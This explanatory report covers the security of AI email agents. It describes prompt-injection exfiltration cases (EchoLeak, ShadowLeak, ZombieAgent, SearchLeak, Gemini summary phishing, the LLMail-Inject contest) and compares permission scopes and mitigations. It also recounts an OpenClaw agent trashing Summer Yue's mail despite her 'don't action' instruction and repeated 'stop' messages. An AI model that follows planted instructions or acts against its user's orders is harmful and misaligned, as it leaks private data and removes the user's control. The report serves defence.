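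Google's setup guide refers only to "sensitive tool calls" and doesn't list them, so it's unclear whether mail between colleagues needs approval. In Studio, Google ties approval to data leaving the organisation. The same rule could plausibly apply here, but Studio has its own settings. Until Google publishes a list, the safe assumption is that mail between colleagues may go out without a prompt.

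Internal mail can do serious harm. For example, a planted message could lead a manager's agent to email everyone's salaries to the whole company. If the approval rule covers only external mail, the agent could send that email without anyone's approval. An administrator can check whether the rule covers internal mail by having a test agent write to a colleague.

Google's server sends the request for approval through a feature of the Model Context Protocol called form elicitation, in which the server sends the client a form to show the user and waits for the answer. An assistant's maker therefore can't remove the prompt just by leaving it out of its own app. Google still depends on the client to display the form and return the user's actual answer.

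#### Checks on the data

According to Help Net Security, Google now checks agents' requests against the organisation's DLP rules and data classification labels. It also records agents' actions and users' approvals in an audit log. An administrator can use the log to see what an agent did and then revoke its access.

New contract terms cover what happens to mail after an agent has read it. Companies that make AI tools may not permanently store raw Workspace data or train models on it. They may keep material derived from it, such as a search index or a profile of the user, for at most 30 days. When a user disconnects the tool, its maker must delete both the raw data and the derived material. Google can't erase what an agent has already read and can't easily inspect another company's servers, so these terms depend on the company's honesty.

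Model Armor, Google's filter for prompt injection, records everything it screens when developers turn on logging. Google warns that this might expose sensitive information. Anyone who can read the logs may be able to read the user's mail.

#### What is live and what is planned

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| From 24 November 2026, over about two weeks | General release of the MCP servers and command-line tool; separate agent identities; approval for sensitive actions; DLP checks; audit and revocation by administrators |
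| 1 February 2027 | Agents must connect through the MCP servers or the command-line tool |
| 1 April 2027 | Google begins charging developers who need higher usage limits |
| Planned, no date given | Users can review an agent's activity and revoke its access; administrators and users can keep agents away from chosen emails, files and folders; approvals that expire |

Gmail's scopes can't give an agent access to a client's messages while hiding a medical letter from it. The option to keep agents away from chosen emails would make this possible.

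The February requirement may be weaker than it sounds. Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an* reports that Google will apply the free tier's usage limits to agents that keep calling its older interfaces directly, whatever their developers pay. Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* reports the same. By these accounts, Google will slow such agents down but won't block them, although their developers will be breaking its terms.

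A usage limit matters to a company that serves thousands of mailboxes, because they all count towards the same total, but it hardly affects one person's agent. The free tier of the MCP servers allows 5,000 requests a day for each project and service. If the limit on direct access is similar, Maya's agent would rarely reach it. An agent that found her token on her computer could still send a draft through Gmail, because that takes only one request.

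### Agents with their own mailbox

Some agents have their own email address and no access to a person's mailbox. Suppose Maya forwards such an agent a conversation about a meeting, and it writes to the other participants from its own address to agree on a time. If the conversation contains a planted instruction, the agent could leak that conversation and anything else in the agent's own mailbox. It couldn't reach the bank statements or password-reset messages in Maya's mailbox, delete her mail, or write to anyone from her address.

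This arrangement reduces the private data an agent can see, so the agent can have more freedom to send. The protection weakens as the agent's mailbox fills up. After a year of forwarded contracts and travel bookings, it contains a good deal of private data, and strangers can write to it if they learn the address. Maya could reduce the risk by deleting old messages and keeping an allow-list of people whose mail the agent accepts. She should also be careful about accounts the agent opens with its own address, because it will receive their password reset links.

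However, the agent can't do much of what people want from an email assistant, such as sorting Maya's inbox, noticing a message she forgot to answer or finding an old receipt. She could set up a rule that forwards all her incoming mail to the agent, but it would then also receive her password resets and medical letters. Even then, it couldn't alter or delete her own copies, or send mail from her account.

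Recipients also benefit from seeing that an agent wrote to them. Google offers part of this in Studio, where a beta setting, on by default, shows a new flow's actions under the flow's name, alongside its owner's details. The flow still runs with its owner's identity, and the setting doesn't give it a separate mailbox.

An organisation that uses Exchange Online can enforce the separation by limiting which mailboxes the agent can access, provided no broader grant in Entra overrides those limits. The agent could not then open an employee's mail, even if a planted message contained instructions to do so.

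## What can go wrong if an agent may only read and classify?

An agent that can only read and classify mail can't send, move or delete it. An attacker can still plant a message that gets the agent to leak private mail to an outsider through a web request, or to mislead its user about what is in the inbox. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants, and a false summary in Google's.

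### Ways out that don't involve sending

A web address can carry data as well as name a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the whole address a visitor requests and commonly logs it. If an agent requests an address containing Maya's mortgage balance, the site's owner can read the balance in the log, whatever the page shows, and Maya may never know that anything loaded.

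The request can come from the agent's browsing tool, from the user clicking a link in the agent's answer, or from the app displaying the answer, if it automatically loads an image from someone else's server. A read-only permission blocks none of these routes, so it doesn't rule out the lethal trifecta. Gmail checks the token when the agent fetches a message, but doesn't control what the agent or the app does with the text afterwards.

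Forbidding agents to put any personal information in web addresses would break ordinary features. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's city. The link helps the user find a car but also tells the search service where the user lives.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could read the victim's email and any file the victim could open, but couldn't send mail.

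The attacker only had to email the victim. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions in it. Confidential material then leaked through an image that the victim's app loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

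Copilot already had defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and an allow-list limited the sites from which the app could load images. Aim Labs got past all three. The allow-list failed because it included one of Microsoft's own services, through which the data could leave.

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating mail from outside senders from a company's internal documents, so that Copilot doesn't process both together as equally trustworthy text. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to exclude outside mail from some of Copilot's work. But when those options are used, an employee who asks where a project stands might get an answer that leaves out the client's latest email.

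They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. That is a strong description, since only researchers are known to have exploited the flaw. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that searches the web, combines many sources and writes a report. OpenAI launched it in February 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Users could connect it to Gmail, which gave one agent both access to private mail and a way to make web requests.

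In *ShadowLeak* (2025), the security company Radware found that a single email could get this agent to send inbox data to an outsider. The victim didn't have to open the email, because the agent came across it while working on the victim's own request. Radware lists personal and health information, business deals, legal strategy and login credentials among the data at risk.

OpenAI's servers sent the data out, whereas EchoLeak had relied on an app on the victim's side. An employer that monitored its own network and computers would have seen nothing unusual. Radware sells security products, so it has an interest in making such threats sound serious, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw.

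Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the patch to early August in *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), and OpenAI told Radware about the patch on 3 September. According to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them, so it could no longer write a user's data into an address, even on explicit instructions.

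### Successors in 2026

Another attack, ZombieAgent, soon got past the restriction. Zvika Babo, who had also worked on ShadowLeak, reported it in September 2025, the same month that OpenAI confirmed the earlier fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the new flaw exposed services including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, and OpenAI closed it in mid-December. Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent on 8 January 2026.

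A routine request to summarise the inbox was enough to trigger ZombieAgent. It could also plant a rule in the agent's long-term memory, so the agent kept collecting private data each time the victim used it. If this had happened to Maya, deleting the email would not have removed the rule. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can still write to its own memory. Switching memory off while the agent handles strangers' mail would prevent this, but the agent would then also forget Maya's preferences.

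*SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the security company Varonis, describes a later flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The flaw was in Copilot's enterprise search and exposed emails, meeting details, private files and the codes people use to log in to other accounts. The victim had to click a link, but the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in early June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*.

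Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to get data out of ChatGPT without sending email or visiting an outside website. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, ChatGPT runs code in separate containers for each account, but containers from different accounts could all use the same internal service for installing software. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched a victim's email from Gmail and passed it through this service to the attacker's own ChatGPT session, while the victim asked an ordinary question and got a normal answer. OpenAI has since shut down that part of the service.

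Researchers found all five of these flaws, and the vendors closed them. But in August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing prompt-injection tools to use against AI agents.

### Rules about which links an agent may open

OpenAI rejected limiting the agent to well-known sites as a way to stop leaks through web addresses, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. The other reason was that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

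OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts keeps a record of addresses it finds on the public web. If the address an agent tries to open is in that record, ChatGPT can open it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The idea is that an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something the agent has just read in Maya's mail.

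OpenAI claims only that this makes a quiet leak through the address much less likely. The page itself may still mislead the user or contain further planted instructions. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to reach a third party. If it finds any, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. The check also covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the mode that ShadowLeak exploited.

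This approach is awkward for email because many links in a mailbox are unique to the recipient, such as those for tracking a parcel, opening a shared document or unsubscribing from a newsletter. A public crawler should never have seen them. If Maya asks where her parcel is, the agent may have to stop and ask about the link that leads to the answer.

#### Google's layers

Google designed each of Gemini's several defences assuming that another might fail. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its work. Google also checks for signs of injection as the model reads. It accepts that no detector catches every attempt, so it also relies on its fixed rules about web addresses and on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites.

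The fixed rules are the most important of these defences against leaks. A classifier has to recognise each new attack, and EchoLeak shows that an attacker can find one it doesn't recognise. A fixed rule can block an address even when the email has completely fooled the model. The protection depends on which addresses the rules allow. Google's description gives no criterion to compare with OpenAI's public index, so an outsider can't judge how many dangerous addresses Gemini allows or how many useful ones it blocks.

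Gemini can also write and run code, which can make web requests. A component called Policy Guardian inspects commands, scripts and outgoing requests before they are executed or sent. Fixed rules handle routine cases, and a language model checks doubtful ones against what the user asked for. The code runs in an isolated virtual machine, which limits the damage a bad command can do, but isolation alone doesn't protect the billing emails that Gemini has brought into it to analyse.

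These defences are part of Gemini. If Maya connects another company's assistant through Google's Gmail MCP server, that company decides which links its assistant may open and whether its app loads images. Google says the company may also replace Model Armor with its own filter, as long as it documents the filter so that users can accept the risk. Before connecting an assistant, Maya would do well to check whether it can browse the web and whether its app loads outside images. An assistant that does neither and has no other tools would have few ways to leak her mail, but it couldn't look up a sender's company or track a parcel.

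### When a message shapes its own summary

People use an agent to summarise mail so they don't have to read all of it. Someone who can influence the summary can therefore influence what the user believes.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. When a user asked Gemini to summarise a planted email, Gemini added a security warning that seemed to come from Google. In one example (TechBriefly, 2025), the false warning was about a compromised Gmail password and gave a support phone number. A user who called the number could have reached a criminal.

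This attack only required Gemini to read one message. Gemini didn't need to search the mailbox or contact a website, so a rule about outbound links would not have helped. The email also needed no attachment or direct link, which gave ordinary mail filters less to detect. A phishing email at least shows the stranger's address at the top, but this warning appeared in the user's own assistant.

Google responded that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of the attack in real use. The demonstration shows that someone could manipulate Gemini's summaries in mid-2025, but not how often an attempt would succeed or whether it would work on Gemini today. The wider problem was still in the news on 25 August 2026, when ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026) linked to a report in the security publication Dark Reading.

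More people now see these summaries, including many who never asked for them. In November, Google (2026) extended Gemini features, including summaries of long threads, to more Workspace users. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, quotes Google's notice as saying that these are on by default, though users can disable them.

#### Labels and priorities

A sender may also try to influence how an agent sorts a message, since the agent relies on text the sender wrote. A recruiter may want every message marked urgent, and a criminal may want a fake invoice classified as a routine payment.

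The risk is greater when an agent sorts a whole morning's mail at once, because it reads a planted message together with the other emails. The planted message might get the agent to mark a fraud warning from Maya's bank as unimportant. The warning would still be in her inbox, unchanged, but she might not look at it until the money was gone.

A developer can reduce this risk by having the model classify each message separately and accepting only answers from a fixed list, such as urgent, normal or junk. A planted message could still get the wrong label, but it couldn't change another message's label or add a false warning. However, the model loses useful context. It can't detect that a second email cancels the meeting in the first, or that three reminders are about the same bill.

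Agents also misjudge messages when nobody is attacking them. If an agent sorts 100 messages a day and gets 1% wrong, it makes one mistake a day, which Maya may never notice if she reads only the mail marked urgent. She can check a draft by reading it, but to check whether a message is unimportant, she has to open mail the agent was supposed to spare her.

One compromise is to let the agent move messages up the list but never hide them, and to keep the sender's address and the mail provider's phishing warnings next to every summary. Maya would still have to skim the rest of her inbox, so the agent would save her less time.

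### Ways to give the agent less to read

An agent can't leak a message it never receives. Gmail and Outlook have permissions that hide message bodies, but none that limit an app to one folder or to recent mail. A developer who wants those limits has to build them into the tool server, which can filter messages before they reach the model.

| Limit | What it hides | What the agent can't do | What can still go wrong |
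|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | The text of messages, and attachments | Summarise mail, answer questions about it or draft an informed reply | Subject lines can reveal private matters, and strangers write them |
| One label or folder | All other mail | Sort the whole inbox or notice a forgotten message elsewhere | An automatic rule may file a stranger's message there |
| A date window, such as the last 30 days | Old contracts, tax papers and receipts | Find an old receipt or check what someone agreed to last year | New login codes and reset links remain visible |
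| No security codes or reset links | Messages that give access to other accounts | Help with a login or warn about an unexpected password reset | The filter may miss some codes and hide some harmless mail |
| No marked messages | Whatever the user or an administrator has marked | Answer questions that depend on those messages | Sensitive mail may be unmarked, and replies may quote marked mail |

With metadata alone, an agent can still group mail by sender, find newsletters and notice that Maya hasn't answered someone for a week. But some companies put login codes in the subject line, and a subject line can also contain a planted instruction.

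Restricting the agent to messages with one label works only if the agent can't apply that label itself. Otherwise, a planted message could lead it to label Maya's bank statements and then read them. Maya should apply the label herself or use a filter that the agent can't change.

A date window that limits the agent to recent mail protects the wrong messages if the main worry is account theft. It hides a contract from 2019, which may be of little use to anyone, but exposes a new password reset link, which is most useful to a thief in the minutes after it arrives. A tool server could instead hide every message for its first hour, so that many one-time codes would expire before the agent could read them. But during that hour the agent couldn't tell Maya that her flight was leaving early.

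Hiding security codes from the agent deals with the problem more directly. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* lists verification codes among the things an attacker could get from a hijacked agent, and SearchLeak exposed such codes. But a filter has to recognise messages from thousands of companies and will miss some. Maya can also get her login codes from an authenticator app where a website allows it. That keeps the codes out of her mailbox without making the agent less useful, but many password-reset links will still arrive by email.

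#### Limiting what Gemini reads

People who use Gemini in Gmail have less choice. *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail* (Ellis, 2026) reports that Gemini has no separate switch for Gmail. According to BGR's *How To Turn Off Gemini In Gmail In Your Google Account*, one setting covers Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps. Android Authority adds that turning off email summaries also cuts off Gemini's access to Drive and Tasks. Someone who doesn't want Gemini to read one medical letter may therefore have to give up its help with documents too.

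Users can ask Gemini for mail from a particular person or week, as Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail (Workspace Labs)* explains. Such a request narrows the search but doesn't limit Gemini's access, because the next request can cover different mail.

Google also promises in *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that Gemini processes only the data a task requires and doesn't retain it, and that Google doesn't train its foundational models on personal emails. These promises address concerns about Google misusing private mail, but they don't prevent a planted message from misleading Gemini during a task.

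Google plans to let people block agents' access to chosen emails. If Google enforces this on its own servers, even a misled agent could not fetch an excluded message. How well the option protects people will also depend on how they can choose the emails. Marking messages by hand would protect a medical letter that Maya already has, but the agent might read the next one before she could mark it. A rule that excluded all mail from her hospital would cover new letters too, but it would miss her sister's reply with the diagnosis quoted underneath, unless the exclusion also applied to copies of the text.

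## What are the risks of letting an agent archive, label or delete mail?

An agent that can reorganise a mailbox can hide a message from the mailbox's owner or destroy it without sending anything. If the agent also has permission to change the mailbox's settings, it can affect mail that hasn't arrived yet.

### How long the user has to undo each change

Archiving, trashing and permanently deleting a message all remove it from the inbox, but they differ in how long the user has to get it back.

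| Change | Time to undo it in Gmail | Time to undo it in Outlook | Harm it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a label (in Outlook, a category) | No limit | No limit | The user looks for a message in the wrong place |
| Mark as read | No limit | No limit | The user assumes they have already dealt with it |
| Archive | No limit | No limit | An urgent message leaves the inbox unseen |
| Move to trash | 30 days | Personal account: 30 days, then 30 more in a recovery folder. Work account: depends on the organisation's policy | Mail is lost if nobody notices in time |
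| Delete permanently | None for the user; 25 days for a Workspace administrator | None for the user, if an app uses Microsoft's command for permanent deletion | The only copy of a message is lost |
| Add a filter | No limit for the filter; the limits above for mail it has moved | Same as Gmail | Future mail is hidden or trashed |
| Add a forwarding rule | No limit for the rule; none for mail already forwarded | Same as Gmail | Someone else receives future mail |
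| Add a delegate | No limit for the access; none for what the delegate has read | Same as Gmail | Another person can use the mailbox |

The first three changes are easy to reverse, but the message may be time-sensitive. If Maya's bank emails her about a payment she didn't make and the agent archives the alert, she can still find it a year later, but by then the money is gone. Marking the alert as read does similar harm if she uses her unread messages as a to-do list.

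Gmail permanently deletes a message after 30 days in the trash, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. In an organisation, an administrator then has another 25 days to restore it, according to *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Microsoft's Outlook.com keeps deleted messages for 30 days in the Deleted Items folder and 30 more in a folder called Recoverable Items. Outlook can also empty Deleted Items whenever the user signs out, which eliminates the first 30 days.

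For work accounts, Exchange keeps deleted mail in the Recoverable Items folder for 14 days by default, and an administrator can extend this to 30, according to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*. A very large deletion can shorten this period, because Exchange starts removing the oldest items early if the folder reaches its warning limit, normally 20 GB.

Permanently deleting mail in Gmail requires the full-access scope, but in Outlook `Mail.ReadWrite` is enough, according to Microsoft's reference page for the *Remove-MgBetaUserMessagePermanent* command. Maya might choose that permission because it doesn't allow sending mail, but it would let an agent permanently delete her messages, moving them where Outlook can't access them.

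Microsoft added permanent deletion to Graph in April 2025. It has legitimate uses, such as clearing out an old mailbox after a company has moved its mail elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) found that Graph deletes items without a confirmation prompt and doesn't report that the deletion succeeded. Exchange then removes the message the next time it processes the mailbox, unless the organisation has placed a hold on the mailbox. According to Microsoft, if a feature called single item recovery is on, an administrator can still find the message with a search tool until the retention period ends.

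Drafts and labels can be harder to recover than messages. A user can't recover a discarded draft, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, and an administrator can't restore one either. A draft-only agent with `gmail.compose` can delete drafts, so it could lose a letter that Maya had spent an evening writing. Administrators also can't restore deleted labels. An agent with only the narrow `gmail.labels` scope could delete the label Maya uses for a legal dispute. The messages would survive, but she would have to work out again which ones belonged together.

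### Settings that outlast the agent

The mail provider stores a filter or forwarding rule with the mailbox and applies it to each new message, whether or not the agent that created it is still connected. If an agent sets up forwarding to a stranger and Maya disconnects the agent the next day, its token stops working but the forwarding continues. Changing her password wouldn't remove the rule either. She would have to find it in her settings, and she has no reason to look there if she thinks disconnecting the agent solved the problem.

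A filter can do harm without forwarding any mail. One that sends all mail from Maya's bank to the trash would hide the bank's warnings from her, and Gmail would delete them after 30 days. Delegation lets another person open the mailbox from their own account, which exposes old mail as well as new.

Limiting the number of changes an agent can make also doesn't contain the harm these settings can cause. Creating a forwarding rule counts as one change, even if the rule leaks ten thousand messages over the following years.

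The simplest protection is to withhold the permission. This matters most in Outlook, where a user can grant it without an administrator, although an organisation may separately block automatic forwarding to outside addresses. An agent without the permission can still suggest a newsletter filter for Maya to create herself.

A developer can also keep sorting rules in the agent's own software. Inbox Zero, an email assistant, runs rules this way and lets a user disable every rule for a mailbox at once. If the user revokes the assistant's access through Google or Microsoft, the features that depend on that access stop. The disadvantage is that sorting stops, so Maya's newsletters would start filling her inbox again.

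### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of an agent discarding mail involved no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw had discarded mail from her inbox against her instructions. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshots.

Yue had been trying the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

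The agent began discarding mail without showing Yue a plan. One command searched the inbox for up to 20 messages. In a note beside a later command, the agent proposed trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list, and in another note it proposed looping until all the old mail was gone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to, and twice told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes.

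According to headlines, the agent had deleted or wiped Yue's inbox. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but the notes in the screenshot also refer to the trash. If the mail went there, Yue had 30 days to retrieve it from Gmail.

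#### Her explanation

Yue blamed compaction. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, which includes the conversation and every email the agent reads. When the context fills up, the software replaces older material with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

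This is plausible. A summary could easily have kept the task of clearing out old mail and dropped the condition that she approve it first. It would also explain why there was no trouble with the toy inbox, which may never have filled the context window.

Yue hadn't fully worked out the cause, though. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she hadn't figured that part out yet. When she asked the agent afterwards, it said it remembered her instruction and had broken it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

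It is also unclear why Yue couldn't stop the agent. PC Gamer reports that another user told her the word "stop" would have aborted the run if she had sent it on its own, but she had sent longer messages that included it. If that user was right, OpenClaw's software would have acted on the single word, while the longer messages went to the model that was already deleting mail. PC Gamer's writer found it odd that she hadn't tried the word alone and said the episode might not be real. The public evidence is her own posts and screenshots, but she called it a "rookie mistake" and had little to gain from inventing a story that embarrassed her.

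### An instruction in the context and a limit at the mail service

Yue's request that the agent wait for her approval was text in the model's context, so it could fail if the software dropped it or the model didn't follow it. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file, which Tom's Hardware describes as effectively surviving compaction. That deals with the first problem, but the rule is still text that the model might not follow, and the agent can edit the file.

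A limit enforced by the mail service doesn't depend on the model's memory. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require read permission. If the agent had held a `gmail.readonly` token for that inbox, Google would have refused every request to trash mail, even after the agent lost her instruction. She could still have let it archive mail in her other accounts, because each account has its own token. The limit would have held only if no broader credential for the same inbox was stored on her computer.

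A user can also stop an agent through the mail service. In Google account settings, for example, they can withdraw an app's access, even from a phone. Doing so would probably have cut off Yue's agent without her having to reach the Mac mini or get the model to follow her instructions.

A token can't replace instructions altogether, though, because one that lets an agent archive Maya's newsletters also lets it trash her tax records.

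### Ways to limit the damage

Suppose Maya has 20,000 unread messages and wants an agent to clear them. Each of the usual precautions would slow this down or leave some of the work to her.

#### Trash or archive instead of deleting

Claude's Gmail connector follows Google's advice to use the trash. Engadget reports that the connector can trash or archive mail but can't permanently delete it. Inbox Zero goes further and advises people testing a workflow to label mail, move it to folders, archive it or mark it as read instead of deleting it, because deleted mail is harder to recover.

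Maya loses very little by archiving if she only wants an empty inbox, since she can still search for the messages. But archiving doesn't help if she has run out of storage. Gmail shares its storage with Google Drive and Google Photos, and a full account may be unable to receive mail. In that case she needs to delete something, and could start by having the agent find the largest old messages for her to check.

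#### A cap on bulk changes

Gmail allows changes to up to 1,000 messages per request, so an agent could archive all of Maya's unread mail in 20 requests. A developer can set a lower cap in the tool server. The cap has to count changes across a whole day or task, because an agent that works in small batches, as Yue's appears to have done, would never exceed a per-request limit.

With a cap of 200 messages a day, the agent would need 100 days to clear Maya's backlog. She would be tempted to raise the cap, which would remove most of the protection just when the agent was making the most changes. She might do better with a high cap on archiving, which she can reverse at any time, and a low cap on trashing.

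#### A log with an undo button

Getting one message back from the trash is easy, but reversing thousands of changes requires knowing each message's previous state. If Maya has 500 messages in her trash and an agent adds 3,000 more, Gmail lets her choose where to move them, but she would have to work out which ones the agent put there. A Workspace administrator can restore permanently deleted mail, but can select it only by date, and the process can take several days.

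A useful log therefore records each message's identifier, its previous labels or folder, and whether it was unread. Software can then reverse the agent's changes without undoing Maya's. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, because a planted message could lead it to erase evidence of what it did. Inbox Zero keeps a history of what its rules have done, so a user can inspect it when a rule goes wrong.

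The log may also help settle who was at fault. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's case at a conference in Barcelona and called for audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end.

An undo button works only if Maya notices the mistake while the mail still exists. She is unlikely to read 20,000 log entries, so she may not discover that a message is missing until she needs it.

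#### A trial run that only proposes changes

In a trial run, the agent lists the changes it would make, and software prevents it from making them. Microsoft's command for permanently deleting a message has a `-WhatIf` switch that reports what the command would do without doing it. Yue asked for a trial run in her instructions to the agent. A developer can enforce one by giving the agent read-only access and having a separate program make the listed changes after the user approves them. That program should change only the messages on the approved list, even if the agent later requests more changes.

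Inbox Zero recommends testing new rules on recent messages. This catches obvious errors, but a small sample, like Yue's toy inbox, can't reveal a problem that appears only at full size. A trial run over the whole mailbox is a better test because it puts the same load on the agent as a real run without changing any mail.

Maya then has to check the result. A list of 20,000 proposals is too long for her to check, and people who get too many approval requests tend to stop reading them. The agent could group the proposals by sender, so that she might have 300 groups to approve instead. But exceptions are easy to miss in a group. An airline may use one address for both advertisements and tickets, and if Maya approves trashing everything from it, she could lose a boarding pass.

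She could reduce the work by first archiving everything older than a year herself, which takes a search and a few clicks in Gmail. The agent, with read-only access, could then list any archived messages that still seem to need an answer. It might miss some, but they would still be in the archive.

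## How much safer is drafting than sending?

Drafting is much safer than sending as long as a person reads each draft properly before sending it. A stranger's email can still influence what the agent writes to Maya's client, and the agent can still make mistakes. But with draft-only access, the message stays in Maya's drafts folder until she sends it, so she can correct or discard it. If the agent is allowed to send, she might first hear of the mistake from the client.

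Draft-only access stops an agent from sending email, but information can still leave the mailbox by other routes, such as web requests and chat messages. Where email is the only route, the protection depends on Maya catching bad drafts before sending them, and some are hard to spot.

### What a reviewer can miss

Suppose Maya's landlord asks whether she wants to renew her lease. The agent searches her mail, finds a message to her sister about a job offer in another city, and drafts a reply that mentions the offer. Everything in the draft is true, so if Maya checks it only for errors, she will send it and the landlord will learn that she might leave. To catch this, she has to consider whether the landlord should know each fact. A developer could prevent the problem by letting the agent read only the current conversation, but then it couldn't look up the rent she agreed to last year.

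A wrong recipient is easy to miss because the text of the message can be perfect. Maya may know two people called Daniel, or a reply to everyone may include a former colleague someone copied in months ago. Mail apps often shorten the displayed recipient list. An assistant can help by showing full addresses and highlighting anyone who wasn't already in the conversation.

Promises are even harder to check. If a client asks for delivery by Friday and the agent drafts a yes, Maya can judge the answer only by checking her calendar. The agent could list every date, price and agreement above the draft, but it may leave out a promise that it failed to identify as one.

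The draft can also change after Maya has read it. For example, she might check a reply at eleven, and the agent might update it at noon when the client writes again with a larger order. If she then presses Send without rereading, she sends text she has never seen. In June, Google's Gmail MCP server had no tool for editing drafts, which prevented this problem unless the agent had another way to use its token.

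An assistant that shows a preview and then sends the message itself has a similar gap, because the message it sends may differ from the preview. Developers can close the gap by recording exactly what the user approved, including the recipients, and refusing to send anything else. In a related check, Nylas, which sells email software to developers, lets them attach a key to each request to send and rejects any later request that reuses the key with different content. The key is mainly meant to stop a repeated request from sending a message twice, but Nylas's sample code creates a new key on every call, so a developer who copied it unchanged could still send duplicates.

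Finally, reviewing takes time. If the agent writes 40 replies a day and Maya gives each one 30 seconds, she spends 20 minutes on them, but 30 seconds is too short to check a figure against a contract. Most of the drafts will be fine, which encourages her to skim.

### What sending adds

Once an agent can send email, an attacker no longer needs Maya's help to get data out and could, for example, have the agent email a contract to a stranger while she is asleep.

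The agent can also deceive people who trust Maya. Its messages come from her real address, so the recipient's mail software has no forged sender to detect. The messages can also appear within genuine conversations. A client who would ignore new bank details from a stranger might accept them from Maya's address in a thread about her own invoice. The client would lose the money, despite never having agreed to deal with an agent and having no way to limit it.

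Some workplace systems can pull a sent message back from a colleague's mailbox, but once it reaches another organisation, Maya can only write again and explain. If a draft-only agent goes wrong overnight, she has a folder of bad drafts to delete, whereas a sending agent could have emailed everyone in her contacts.

### A contest to make an assistant send email

Microsoft researchers and their partners used a public contest to test how easily an outsider can trigger the sending tool. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which had 839 participants and ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Each participant played an attacker who could put one email at a time into a simulated mailbox. A simulated user then asked an assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about it. The attacker succeeded if the assistant emailed a set text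 to a set outside address and no defence detected the attack. At the hardest of the four levels, the assistant's email had to contain a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox.

The organisers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3, and several defences:

- A text classifier flags messages that look like attacks.
- Spotlighting marks the text of emails so that the model can tell it from the user's request.
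- TaskTracker examines the model's internal activity for signs that reading an email has shifted its task.
- An LLM judge is a second language model that looks for attacks.

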